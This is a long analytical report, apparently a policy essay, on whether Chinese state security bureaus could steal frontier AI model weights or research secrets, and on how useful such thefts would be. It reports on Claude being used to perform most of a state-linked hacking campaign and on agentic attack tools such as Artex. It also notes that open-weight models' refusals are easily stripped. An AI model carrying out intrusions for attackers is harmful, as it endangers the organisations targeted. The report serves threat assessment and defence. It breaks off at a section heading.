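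Published research is free and has been very valuable. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. DeepSeek published how it trained R1, so American companies have learned from Chinese ones as well. Frontier developers have since become more secretive, and their papers often leave out details a competitor would need to repeat the work.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and explains in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in secrecy and may exaggerate the danger, but it clearly thinks that research results alone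 would help a rival.

### China's own models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. A Chinese agency can use one without breaking into anything, and can train it further or remove its refusals. Researchers showed in May 2026 that removing an open-weight model's safeguards is quick and easy.

The leading open-weight models are good enough to make theft less attractive. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that they were four to seven months behind the best American models, depending on the measure. It tested Chinese models from mid-April, before Kimi K3 came out. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company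 Z.AI. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months.

These estimates compare released models. Someone who stole the weights of a newly released American model would gain a lead of roughly half a year over the models that are already free. That lead could be important in a field that moves this quickly, but it is worth much less than a technology that China would otherwise need ten years to develop.

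### The problem of using stolen technology

Stolen technology is often hard to use. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that a country cannot copy them from designs alone. It also needs skills that engineers and organisations learn through long experience and never fully write down. Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, but China had much more trouble building a fighter to match the American F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage.

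The Jiangsu bureau's pursuit of an airliner engine fits their argument. The hacking began in 2010, and the stolen information may have helped Chinese engineers. But when China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, it still flew on engines imported from a French-American joint venture.

Critics of this argument point out that a country can threaten a rival without matching its best aircraft. Others doubt that the argument applies to software. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that technology with a large civilian market tends to spread faster than technology made only for armies. AI has such a market, and many people outside the leading American companies know how to work with the technology.

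A thief can run stolen model weights without understanding how they work, because the weights already capture the skill that went into training the model. The thief also needs the software that tells a computer how to use the weights, but could steal that too or adapt existing programs. Chinese companies already run very large models of their own, so they have engineers who could do this.

The thief also needs chips, and the number depends on the model's use. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 15 of them to hold one copy. In practice, two servers with eight chips each would be enough for a small team. A company serving the model to millions of customers would need thousands. China has about 14 percent of the world's most advanced AI computing power, compared with 74 percent for the United States, according to an October 2025 estimate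 cited by Just Security.

Chip shortages would therefore limit a company much more than an intelligence service. China also has several ways to get more chips. In January 2026, the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of H200s to Chinese commercial buyers and began to consider them case by case. Chinese laboratories also use data centres abroad, and a senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

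Research secrets are harder to use, as Ding's files show. Many of them concerned hardware Google had designed for its own data centres. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls this the part of Google that is "genuinely difficult to replicate". A start-up with the blueprints would still need a factory able to make the chips. A data recipe or a list of failed experiments is much easier to transfer if the recipient already trains large models.

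### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model still works as well a year later, but better ones soon appear. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how soon. The table gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

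| Model | Released to the public? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | No | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | No | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | No | 186.3 |

Anthropic's unreleased weights have become a more attractive target as the gap between its internal and public models has grown. In August, its internal model scored 1.2 points higher than Fable 5.1, its best public model. By November, the lead over Fable 5.2 was 6.9 points. If hackers had copied the August internal model, it would have stayed ahead of Anthropic's public models only until the company released Opus 5.5 in September. A copy of the September internal model would still score higher than Fable 5.2.

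Chinese open-weight models would take longer to catch up. If they stay four to seven months behind the released American models, they will match the August model between about January and April 2027. The thief would have had a better model than the free alternatives for five to eight months, minus the time needed to copy it and get it running.

Bureau operations can easily take longer than that. The Hainan hackers' intrusions at the Pennsylvania university lasted almost 20 months, and a developer would now release several generations of models in that time. Hackers who stayed in the network could copy each new model, but a single copy would soon be out of date. An airliner design, by contrast, can stay in production for decades, so stolen information about it can still be useful many years later.

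A stolen model could lose its value for hacking even sooner. If it is unusually good at finding software flaws, the thief can use it to exploit flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. Once defenders have a model of similar ability, they can look for the same flaws. The thief's advantage therefore depends partly on how long the developer withholds the model from defenders.

### Research secrets compared with weights

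Kaplan's article also suggests that research secrets have become more valuable relative to weights. He wrote that better ways to train models account for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

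About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could do 10^26 calculations in roughly three months. A large Chinese company could plausibly assemble a cluster that big or rent one abroad. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, a company that knew Anthropic's methods might train a comparable model itself. It could then keep improving that model, which would be harder if it had stolen the weights but didn't know how Anthropic had produced them.

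Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which research progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the amount of research work and C is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff but a fifth of the computing power would progress about half as fast.

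Stolen research results could partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a developer tested 100 ideas and five worked, a rival with the results could go straight to those five. Research secrets are therefore especially useful to developers that have good engineers but too few chips, as many in China do.

However, a company with too little computing power might steal an excellent method and gain almost nothing from it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

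Methods go out of date as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. A company that stole the leader's methods and learned nothing new for a year would then need roughly three to four times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

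Research secrets probably stay useful for longer than weights, although nobody has measured how much longer. This is because a competent company would combine the stolen methods with its own, and a record of failed experiments would save it work until its researchers moved on to other problems.

### Who would gain enough to justify the effort?

A Chinese AI company would gain most from research secrets, which are easier to hide in a product than stolen weights. It would also need many more chips to serve customers with a stolen model, and it already gets some of the capabilities of released models through distillation.

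The military has less to gain from stealing weights. Just Security cites research that found dozens of army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. An army needs time to test a model and build it into other systems, and a lead of about half a year could be gone before soldiers used it. It also needs someone to maintain the model, and a Chinese developer can maintain its own model more easily than a stolen one. Stolen research could still help the army indirectly, by improving the models that Chinese companies sell it.

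The MSS itself is the most plausible user of stolen weights, since it would need only a few servers and would have no product whose origins it had to explain. The best target would be an unreleased model that was much better at hacking than anything China had, because China could not distill it without access to its outputs, and even a few months of use might be valuable. The MSS could also study the weights of a model that American agencies use, looking for inputs that make the model misbehave.

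A bureau that wants to help Chinese industry gets more for its effort by stealing research secrets than by stealing weights. Some of those secrets are in emails, which bureaus and their contractors have long known how to steal. Stealing weights makes sense mainly when China cannot get a model's abilities any other way and the MSS is ready to use the model at once.

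## Which bureau capabilities would carry over to an AI developer?

Most of the bureaus' hacking techniques would work against an AI developer's emails and research documents. Copying the model weights would be harder, because a developer can keep them on a few closely guarded machines. No public case shows a bureau stealing anything guarded that well.

Five methods recur in the court records. The cases in the table are allegations from indictments, and each names a bureau.

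| Method | Best-documented case | Exposure at an AI developer | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through suppliers | Hubei: seven managed service providers, 2017 to 2019 | Cloud hosts, contractors, coding tools | Well for office systems and training data; unproven for large cloud platforms |
| Attacks on internet-facing systems | Shanghai: Exchange email servers, 2021 | Remote-access devices, login pages, code repositories | Well as a way in; several steps short of the weights |
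| Deceptive email and stolen passwords | Hainan: universities and naval contractors, 2012 to 2017 | Staff and research partners | Very well for email and research; less well for weights |
| Recruitment of insiders | Jiangsu: an aerospace manufacturer's office in Suzhou, 2014 | Staff and contractors | Well for research secrets, though harder outside China |
| Long quiet presence | Hainan: a Californian university, 2012 to 2018 | Research and office networks | Well for research secrets; less well for weights, which age quickly |

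Bureaus can also get tools from elsewhere in the system. The US Department of Justice alleges that in May 2012 officers of the Hainan bureau received malware from the MSS to use against foreign victims. A technique one bureau used may therefore be available to others.

### Entry through suppliers

The Hubei bureau's hackers allegedly entered seven managed service providers. At one of them, they started with a backup server and reached at least 35 devices, then at least 15 servers in the networks of up to seven customers. Three of those customers were also managed service providers, so the hackers could have moved on to those providers' customers, though the U.S. Department of Justice does not allege that they did. APT10, the group in the Tianjin case, worked on a larger scale and reached clients in at least 12 countries through a single provider.

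An AI developer's most important supplier is usually the cloud platform that rents it computing power. The Hubei method would not work there without changes. A managed service provider's staff often have administrator access to customers' machines, which the hackers took over, but a large cloud platform keeps its customers' systems separate and limits what its own staff can do.

The closest precedent is the Storm-0558 intrusion. In 2023, Microsoft reported that this China-based group had used a stolen Microsoft key to read email that about 25 organisations kept in Microsoft's cloud. The case shows that a breach of a large platform can expose its customers' data, though the data here was email. Microsoft did not name the agency behind the group, so the intrusion can't be counted as a bureau case.

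Smaller suppliers look much more like the bureaus' past victims. A developer may use outside firms for IT support, for recruitment, and to hire experts who write worked solutions for its models to learn from. The firms that hire these experts hold some of the training data, so hackers might be able to steal it without entering the developer's network.

Chinese hackers have recently been trying another way in, through software suppliers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a group called Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations through ConnectWise, whose software many managed service providers use to run their customers' computers. The group gained privileged access at some of those organisations. The security company Wiz then found similar activity against other software companies, according to *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940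 hits software vendors* (IntelFusions, 2026). Wiz describes the group as aligned with the Chinese state but does not name an agency.

AI developers write a great deal of code, so attackers could also reach them through their coding tools. On 29 October 2026, someone placed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a popular code editor. Ghosts in the Machine's *200 Targets, 11 Days* (2026) reports that it stayed there for eleven hours and affected at most 5,000 machines. The account doesn't identify who did it, so the incident is evidence that AI developers are exposed to this kind of attack, but not that any bureau is interested in using it.

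The bureaus' practice of breaking in through suppliers would carry over well to a developer's office systems and some of its training data. Whether it would reach the model weights depends mostly on the cloud platform, and the bureau cases contain almost no evidence about that.

### Attacks on internet-facing systems

Some systems have to accept connections from the internet, and a hacker who finds a flaw in one does not need to trick anybody. Prosecutors allege that Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, working for the Shanghai bureau, used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into the email servers of a university in Texas and an international law firm. The pair allegedly searched the firm's mailboxes for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

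When the charges became public, the FBI said that Hafnium, the group the two men allegedly belonged to, had targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and got into more than 12,700, or about one in five. The figures cover the whole group, so they overstate what the Shanghai bureau is accused of ordering.

Hafnium used the flaws before Microsoft had released a fix. In 2016, Hubei's hackers allegedly used a flaw unknown to the software's maker against a defence contractor. A developer that installed every update promptly would still have been exposed to both attacks.

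A frontier AI developer probably doesn't run its own Exchange server, since most young technology companies rent their email from Google or Microsoft. But it still has remote-access devices, login pages and code repositories that staff use from home. Recent intruders have favoured remote-access devices. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes a "China-nexus" group that often enters through equipment at the edge of a network and moves from there to the company's virtual machine management software, which can control many servers at once.

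An AI developer also has an exposure that the bureaus' past victims lacked. The public sends queries to its main product, and the machines that process them must hold a copy of the weights. Developers put layers of other software between users and those machines, and none of the bureau cases involves an attack through a model's public interface. Still, an AI developer can't keep its most valuable files only on computers that don't serve customers, as a jet-engine maker can with its designs.

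The Exchange campaign is good evidence that bureau hackers can get a foothold in a network. To reach the model weights, they would need more access inside it, and how much more depends on how well the developer has separated its systems.

### Deceptive email and stolen passwords

Hainan's hackers were persistent, and their phishing emails were often convincing. They created online profiles to back up their false identities, including a LinkedIn account for someone supposedly educated in Saudi Arabia, which they made while emailing Saudi ministries. They also stole the passwords of administrators, who have access to far more of a network than ordinary staff.

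Their most effective technique was to send email from other people's real accounts. On 6 December 2017, they allegedly used a Californian professor's account to send malware to 32 recipients, one of them at a company that makes aircraft and marine craft. That summer, they had used two accounts at a German industrial conglomerate to email staff at several other companies, including the Virginia contractor from which they later stole submarine data.

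AI developers are vulnerable to the same approach because their researchers put their names on papers, speak at conferences and work with universities. A researcher who would delete a stranger's attachment might well open a draft from a co-author, and a university's email is often easier to break into than a developer's.

Attackers can also obtain passwords without deceiving anyone. CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that a group it calls Murky Panda had affected more than 340 American organisations by password-spraying, or trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. It also found that Chinese groups had targeted technology companies more than any other industry. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike warns of uptick in Silk Typhoon attacks this summer* identifies Murky Panda as Silk Typhoon, but that label is too broad to tie these attacks to the Shanghai bureau.

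Security keys, small devices that staff use to log in, defeat most password theft because they do not work on a fake login page. They protect less against malware that takes over a computer where the employee is already logged in. SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff carried this kind of malware, although OpenAI says it blocked them.

Of the five methods, this one transfers best, because it depends more on people's habits than on the victim's industry. One successful email could give a bureau a developer's policy correspondence and many of its research documents. Few employees need access to copy the weights, so an ordinary employee's account should not be enough to take them.

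### Recruitment of insiders

The Jiangsu bureau used insiders and hackers together. According to the October 2018 indictment, a bureau officer gave malware to an employee at the French aerospace manufacturer's Suzhou office, and in January 2014 the employee put it on a company computer. A month later, foreign police warned the manufacturer about the malware. The office's head of IT and security allegedly passed the warning to the bureau, and that same day the hackers deleted a web domain that could have helped investigators trace them.

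The tip-off may have been more useful than the infection, because hackers can often find another way into a network but can rarely learn within hours that a victim has noticed them. An insider on an AI developer's security team could do similar damage without access to the models.

The evidence for a different Jiangsu operation is stronger, because a jury heard it before convicting the officer responsible in 2021. He invited aviation experts to China, often to give a talk at a university, and paid for their travel plus a fee. An engineer at GE Aviation accepted in 2017, and the officer later asked him for technical information. The company found out and worked with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested the officer in 2018 when he travelled to Europe to meet the engineer.

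AI researchers are routinely invited to give talks, so this approach would carry over with little change. The Suzhou operation would be harder to repeat because Suzhou is in Jiangsu province, where the bureau could easily meet the employees and had the power of the state behind it. Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic live beyond any bureau's direct reach, though a bureau could still approach them online or when they travelled.

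Linwei Ding's thefts at Google show how much an insider could take without help from hackers. A jury also convicted him of economic espionage for China's benefit, but the judge later threw out those convictions. No public case shows a bureau recruiting someone inside a frontier AI developer. If a bureau did, research secrets would be the easiest to take, since many employees need to read them to do their jobs.

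### Long quiet presence

Hainan's hackers first installed malware at the Californian university in September 2012. On 21 June 2017, almost five years later, they stole acoustics research from its marine centre. Prosecutors also say the hackers prepared malware in January 2018 and later used it against the same university.

The indictment lists no new malware there between November 2012 and September 2015, so the hackers may have lost access and broken in again rather than stayed inside the whole time. The evidence of continuous access is stronger at a Californian IT company, where the hackers installed malware in January 2013 and were still using malware and stealing passwords in August 2014.

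They kept their access partly by watching the defenders. When security companies published research on the group, its members read it and changed their methods. Hubei's hackers were just as careful at the American steel company in 2018. Within about seven weeks, the company had started to act against their malware. On 26 April, the hackers silenced that malware so that the company would not find a second piece they had installed as a backup.

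More recent groups have stayed almost as long. CISA found that hackers working for the Chinese state kept access to a victim's systems for about 17 months, from at least April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign*. CISA's advisory does not name the MSS.

Hackers should find it harder to stay hidden at a frontier AI developer than at a university in 2012, because the developer has more money for security and a stronger reason to spend it. But it also hires quickly and keeps adding computers and software, and an intruder's activity is less likely to look odd in a network that changes every week. Long access would be particularly useful for stealing research secrets, since hackers could read about each experiment as the results came in.

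### How long would it take to copy a model out?

Developers usually do not publish the size of their closed models, but open-weight models give a sense of it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters (weights), and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. DeepSeek published V3 mostly in a format that uses one byte per parameter.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second would take about 22 hours. If the developer let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the network, it would take 100 days. The table compares such a theft with past ones. The transfer times are calculations, since prosecutors do not say how fast the hackers copied the data.

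| Data | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time under a 10 GB daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research document, for illustration | 5 MB | Under a second | Same day |
| Archive about a new product, Trimble | 252 MB | 20 seconds | Same day |
| Drug research, company in Massachusetts | 2 GB | Under 3 minutes | Same day |
| Files from Siemens | 407 GB | 9 hours | 41 days |
| DeepSeek V3, one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 15 hours | 68 days |
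| Trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 100 days |
| Files from an engineering company | 1.2 TB | 27 hours | 120 days |
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes each | 2 TB | 44 hours | 200 days |

The size of a model's weights is not in itself much of an obstacle to stealing them. The two hackers in the Guangdong case allegedly took more data from one engineering company than the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up. They may have done so for private profit, and the Siemens theft is even weaker evidence of what MSS bureaus can do, because Boyusec's link to the MSS is disputed. But both cases show that hackers can move this much data.

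A daily limit would help even against patient intruders, because every extra day gives the developer another chance to notice and a stolen model loses value while the copying goes on. If a thief could expect a lead of five to eight months over free Chinese models, 100 days of copying would use up between two-fifths and two-thirds of it. But intruders in some of these cases stayed much longer than 100 days, and 17 months at 10 gigabytes a day would be enough to copy about 5 terabytes. Hainan's hackers were also patient, spreading the theft of about 900 files of chemical formulas over 78 days.

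The same limit would do almost nothing to protect research secrets. Five megabytes of plain text is roughly 2,000 pages, and an attacker could copy out 2,000 files of that size every day without exceeding the limit. *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, September 2026) reports about the kind of theft that the limit would miss. Even 10,000 documents of a megabyte each could be taken in one day.

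The cases also don't show a bureau overcoming the strongest protections available for model weights. Some modern chips can keep a model encrypted in memory and release the key only to software the developer has approved. Nobody has publicly accused a bureau of defeating such hardware, or of copying files from a cluster of AI chips. But most of the alleged hacking happened before developers had much reason to use these protections, so the lack of accusations is weak evidence about whether a bureau could get past them now.

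### Do AI tools reduce the need for skilled staff?

The bureaus' older cases suggest that good staff were hard to find. In February 2011, a Hainan officer asked a former classmate to help him find people skilled at network attacks. In 2013 and 2016, the bureau's front company arranged hacking competitions with prize money at a local university to find recruits. The hackers also needed translators, and in January 2018 they recruited Cambodian linguists to read what they had stolen from Cambodia's government.

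AI models can now do most of that translation and a rapidly increasing share of the hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) described suspected Chinese hackers who used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and correct their code. Their targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American universities. OpenAI found that the hackers had become somewhat more efficient but had gained no new abilities. It thought their work served Chinese intelligence needs but did not name an agency, so the attribution is "China-linked".

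A month later, Anthropic reported a campaign in which hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state but did not name the MSS, and it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its claims.

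Anthropic could see what these hackers were doing because they were using its service. Hackers who run a model themselves avoid this monitoring. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that Google suspects the group UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model in cloud systems it had broken into, and so using its victims' computing power too. The group has targeted North American research organisations since 2023, and some did not detect it for more than a year.

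UNC6508 is especially relevant to AI developers because Google says the group has also targeted proprietary AI research. Ticong does not name the organisations targeted or report what the group obtained. Google calls the group "China-linked", which does not tie it to the MSS. The group's method would also be convenient to use against an AI developer, because one more model running on a large cluster might attract little attention.

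#### Artex

Artex is a program that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. A Chinese developer released it in July 2026 for testing an organisation's own defences, and attackers soon adopted it. By the time the developer closed the code on 8 October, users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to IntelFusions. Artex relies on other developers' models, such as DeepSeek's.

The best-documented espionage campaign using Artex began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) calls the group state-sponsored and reports that the targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, medicines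 and defence. It does not mention an AI developer. Neither article connects the group to the MSS.

The agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times a human's pace, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). In one intrusion they read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $420 at 30 cents per million, roughly what DeepSeek charged in late 2025. By comparison, the contractor i-Soon charged at least $10,000 for each inbox it broke into, although its price covered much more than computing.

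In one of the intrusions, the hackers gained the ability to send administrative commands to thousands of cloud machines. An AI developer's cluster may also consist of thousands of centrally controlled machines, so this intrusion resembles an attack on a model more than anything in the bureau indictments does. But it does not show that the group could have found and copied a model's weights.

The campaign was less successful than some headlines suggested. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) ran under a headline that put the number of compromised targets at 140, whereas The Hacker News reports confirmed activity inside nine organisations. The two may be counting different things. Nine out of 200 is under 5 percent, compared with about 21 percent for Hafnium's Exchange campaign, which came before hackers had tools like this. The counts are not strictly comparable,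 but they suggest that an unknown flaw in widely used software can still be more useful to hackers than a team of AI agents.

#### The breaches at American agencies

In late November 2026, the CIA and at least two other American agencies found that hackers had entered a system they use to analyse public information. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Some early signs pointed to China, including the use of a program called Artex, but this was weak evidence because thousands of people had copies of it.

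Officials had become more certain by 4 December. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that they were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the spy agencies' system. They thought such hackers had probably also used Artex against an FBI crime database. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) adds the Agriculture Department to the likely victims. China routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

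All these breaches are therefore "China-linked", though confidence is higher for the first than for the others. The closest connection to the MSS is indirect. Microsoft has said that Salt Typhoon uses Artex, and companies that Western agencies tie to the group's activity have supplied both the MSS and the army.

The victims' names can make a breach sound more serious than it was. People familiar with the spy agencies' breach said that it had not put classified material at risk, although the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carried a headline about "classified" systems. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an office system or a research tool, not the machines that hold its best model.

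#### What the tools change

Artex mostly tries known flaws that victims have not yet fixed. It is fast, but Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, said that Artex's users are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Noisy attacks suit a hacker who wants to try 200 organisations and keep access to any he can break into, but they are a poor way to copy a terabyte over 100 days from a company that is watching for it.

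So far, AI tools have helped small teams attack more organisations, but have helped less with the hardest problems inside a well-defended one. Vapor Panda still needed a person to direct its agents and help them avoid security software. Better models may change this quickly, since only a year passed between some hackers using ChatGPT to polish their emails and others using Artex on hundreds of targets.

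Less skilled hackers may gain the most from AI agents for now. In October 2026, CrowdStrike warned that such hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the following year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). The bureaus already buy from contractors like i-Soon, which sometimes break into targets before they have a buyer. With agents doing the routine work, such a contractor could try to break into every small supplier and university partner of an AI developer without waiting for a bureau to ask.

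## Where do the inferences go further than the evidence?

Even if a bureau could attack an AI developer, that does not show that anyone has told it to. People who say that bureaus are after frontier model weights usually argue from past victims. They reason that bureaus hacked aerospace firms, drug researchers and software companies because China wanted their technology, and that China now wants AI. They conclude that the bureaus must want the weights because those are the most valuable thing an AI company has.

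This argument assumes that the known victims are typical, that recent victims have had time to come to light, and that the hackers in the news work for the MSS. Some of the people who make it most forcefully also sell protection against Chinese hackers.

### Which cases become public

An intrusion appears in an indictment only if someone detects it, the authorities hear about it, investigators identify the hackers, and prosecutors decide that charging them is worth revealing some of what they know. Most intrusions never get that far. The Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, which announced Xu Zewei's first appearance in an American court, describes only two of the more than 12,700 American organisations that Hafnium compromised: a university and a law firm.

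Prosecutors' location affects which victims they describe, because they normally have to file a case in a district where part of the crime took place. Xu's prosecutors work in the Southern District of Texas, where both universities mentioned in their announcement are located. The U.S. Department of Justice filed the Hainan case in San Diego, and at least four of the victims it lists are Californian.

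Prosecutors warn against inferring too much from who was hacked. The Department of Justice says China's hacking contractors "cast a wide net" for vulnerable computers and then look for information they can sell. It calls this approach "largely indiscriminate" and says the stolen information is often of no interest to the Chinese government. An officer's order to read particular virologists' email is therefore much better evidence of what a bureau wants than the fact that a company was hacked.

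Courts have tested very little of the record. The main exception is the case of Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu officer whom a jury convicted in 2021, but it centred on recruiting aviation experts. If Xu Zewei goes to trial, his may be the first jury to hear evidence that a bureau directed hackers to break into American networks from China.

Other trials, none of them about an MSS bureau, show how much of an accusation can fail in court. Former Google engineer Linwei Ding's theft convictions stood, but the allegation of a benefit to China's government failed. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that a jury found Huawei guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets but rejected the broader charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. According to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*,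 prosecutors abandoned a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial.

Selection bias weakens some conclusions more than others. One well-documented theft is enough to show that a bureau has stolen a certain kind of technology, even if the case is unusual. Showing that the bureau prefers that technology to others would require a representative sample of its victims, which nobody outside the Chinese and perhaps the American government has.

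The record's American slant is also less of a problem here than for most industries, because the leading frontier AI developers are American. Relying on prosecuted cases can understate the MSS's interest in AI as easily as overstate it, since thefts that nobody noticed are the least likely to be prosecuted.

### How long cases take

The table takes one dated act from each of six cases and gives the time until prosecutors made it public.

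| Case | Alleged act | Made public | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Thefts from drug companies, early 2019 | July 2020 | About 1.5 |
| Jiangsu | Malware at the Suzhou office, January 2014 | October 2018 | 4.8 |
| Shanghai | Break-in at a Texas university, February 2020 | July 2025 | 5.4 |
| Hubei | Intrusion at a steel company, March 2018 | March 2024 | 6.0 |
| i-Soon | Sale of Taiwanese foreign ministry inboxes, June 2018 | March 2025 | 6.8 |
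| Hainan | Malware at the Ebola research facility, November 2012 | July 2021 | 8.7 |

At the median delay of 5.7 years between intrusion and indictment, an intrusion in mid-2025 would appear in an indictment in early 2031. With the shortest delay in the table, it would appear around the end of 2026, and with the longest, in early 2034.

These figures are rough and would change with a different choice of acts, since the Hainan indictment also covers a theft of submarine data less than four years before publication. The true delays are probably longer, because the table can include only cases that have already become public.

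Bringing a hacker to court takes even longer. Xu Zewei appeared before a judge in Houston in April 2026, more than six years after the first break-in he is accused of. He was there only because Italian police had arrested him in Milan. On the same timetable, a hacker who broke into an AI developer in mid-2025 would appear in court in the second half of 2031.

However, news of an attack often comes out long before an indictment does. Microsoft disclosed the Hafnium campaign in March 2021, within months of its start, and the United States and its partners attributed it to the MSS that July. The Department of Justice unsealed charges naming the Shanghai bureau four years later. An attack on an AI developer could likewise become known within months, even if the bureau responsible stayed unnamed for years. The lack of any public report of such an attack is therefore stronger evidence that none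 has happened than the lack of an indictment is.

Nobody can report an intrusion before someone finds it. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reports that the group Warp Panda kept access to one victim's systems for 22 months, until mid-2025. A hacker who broke into an AI developer's systems in spring 2025 and stayed as long would still be there.

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, a lack of public cases will be weaker evidence in future than it has been. The Artex attacks are evidence against this for now, since the attackers gave up stealth for speed.

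### What silence is worth

A simple calculation shows how little a lack of reports may prove. The numbers are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a bureau broke into a frontier AI developer in 2025, and that such a break-in would have had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. In 100 possible worlds, 50 had a break-in, which became public in 10 and stayed hidden in 40. The other 50 had no break-in and no report. That makes 90 worlds without a report, 40 of which had a break-in. The absence of a report should therefore lower the estimate from 50 percent to 40/90, or about 44 percent.

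If p is the original estimate of the probability that a break-in happened, and d is the chance that such a break-in would have become public, then the estimate given no public report is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

| Chance that a break-in would be public by now | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% | 2% |

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a large campaign than a small one. If bureaus had broken into developers five times, and each break-in had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming public, all five would stay hidden about a third of the time. The 50 percent estimate would then fall to 25 percent.

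The absence of public reports of a breach always lowers the probability that the hackers succeeded, at least a little, so it is a mistake to argue that they must have succeeded because nobody has caught them. But if a successful breach is unlikely to become public, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the starting estimate, and no data show whether 50 percent is a more sensible starting point than 10.

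### From "China-linked" to the MSS

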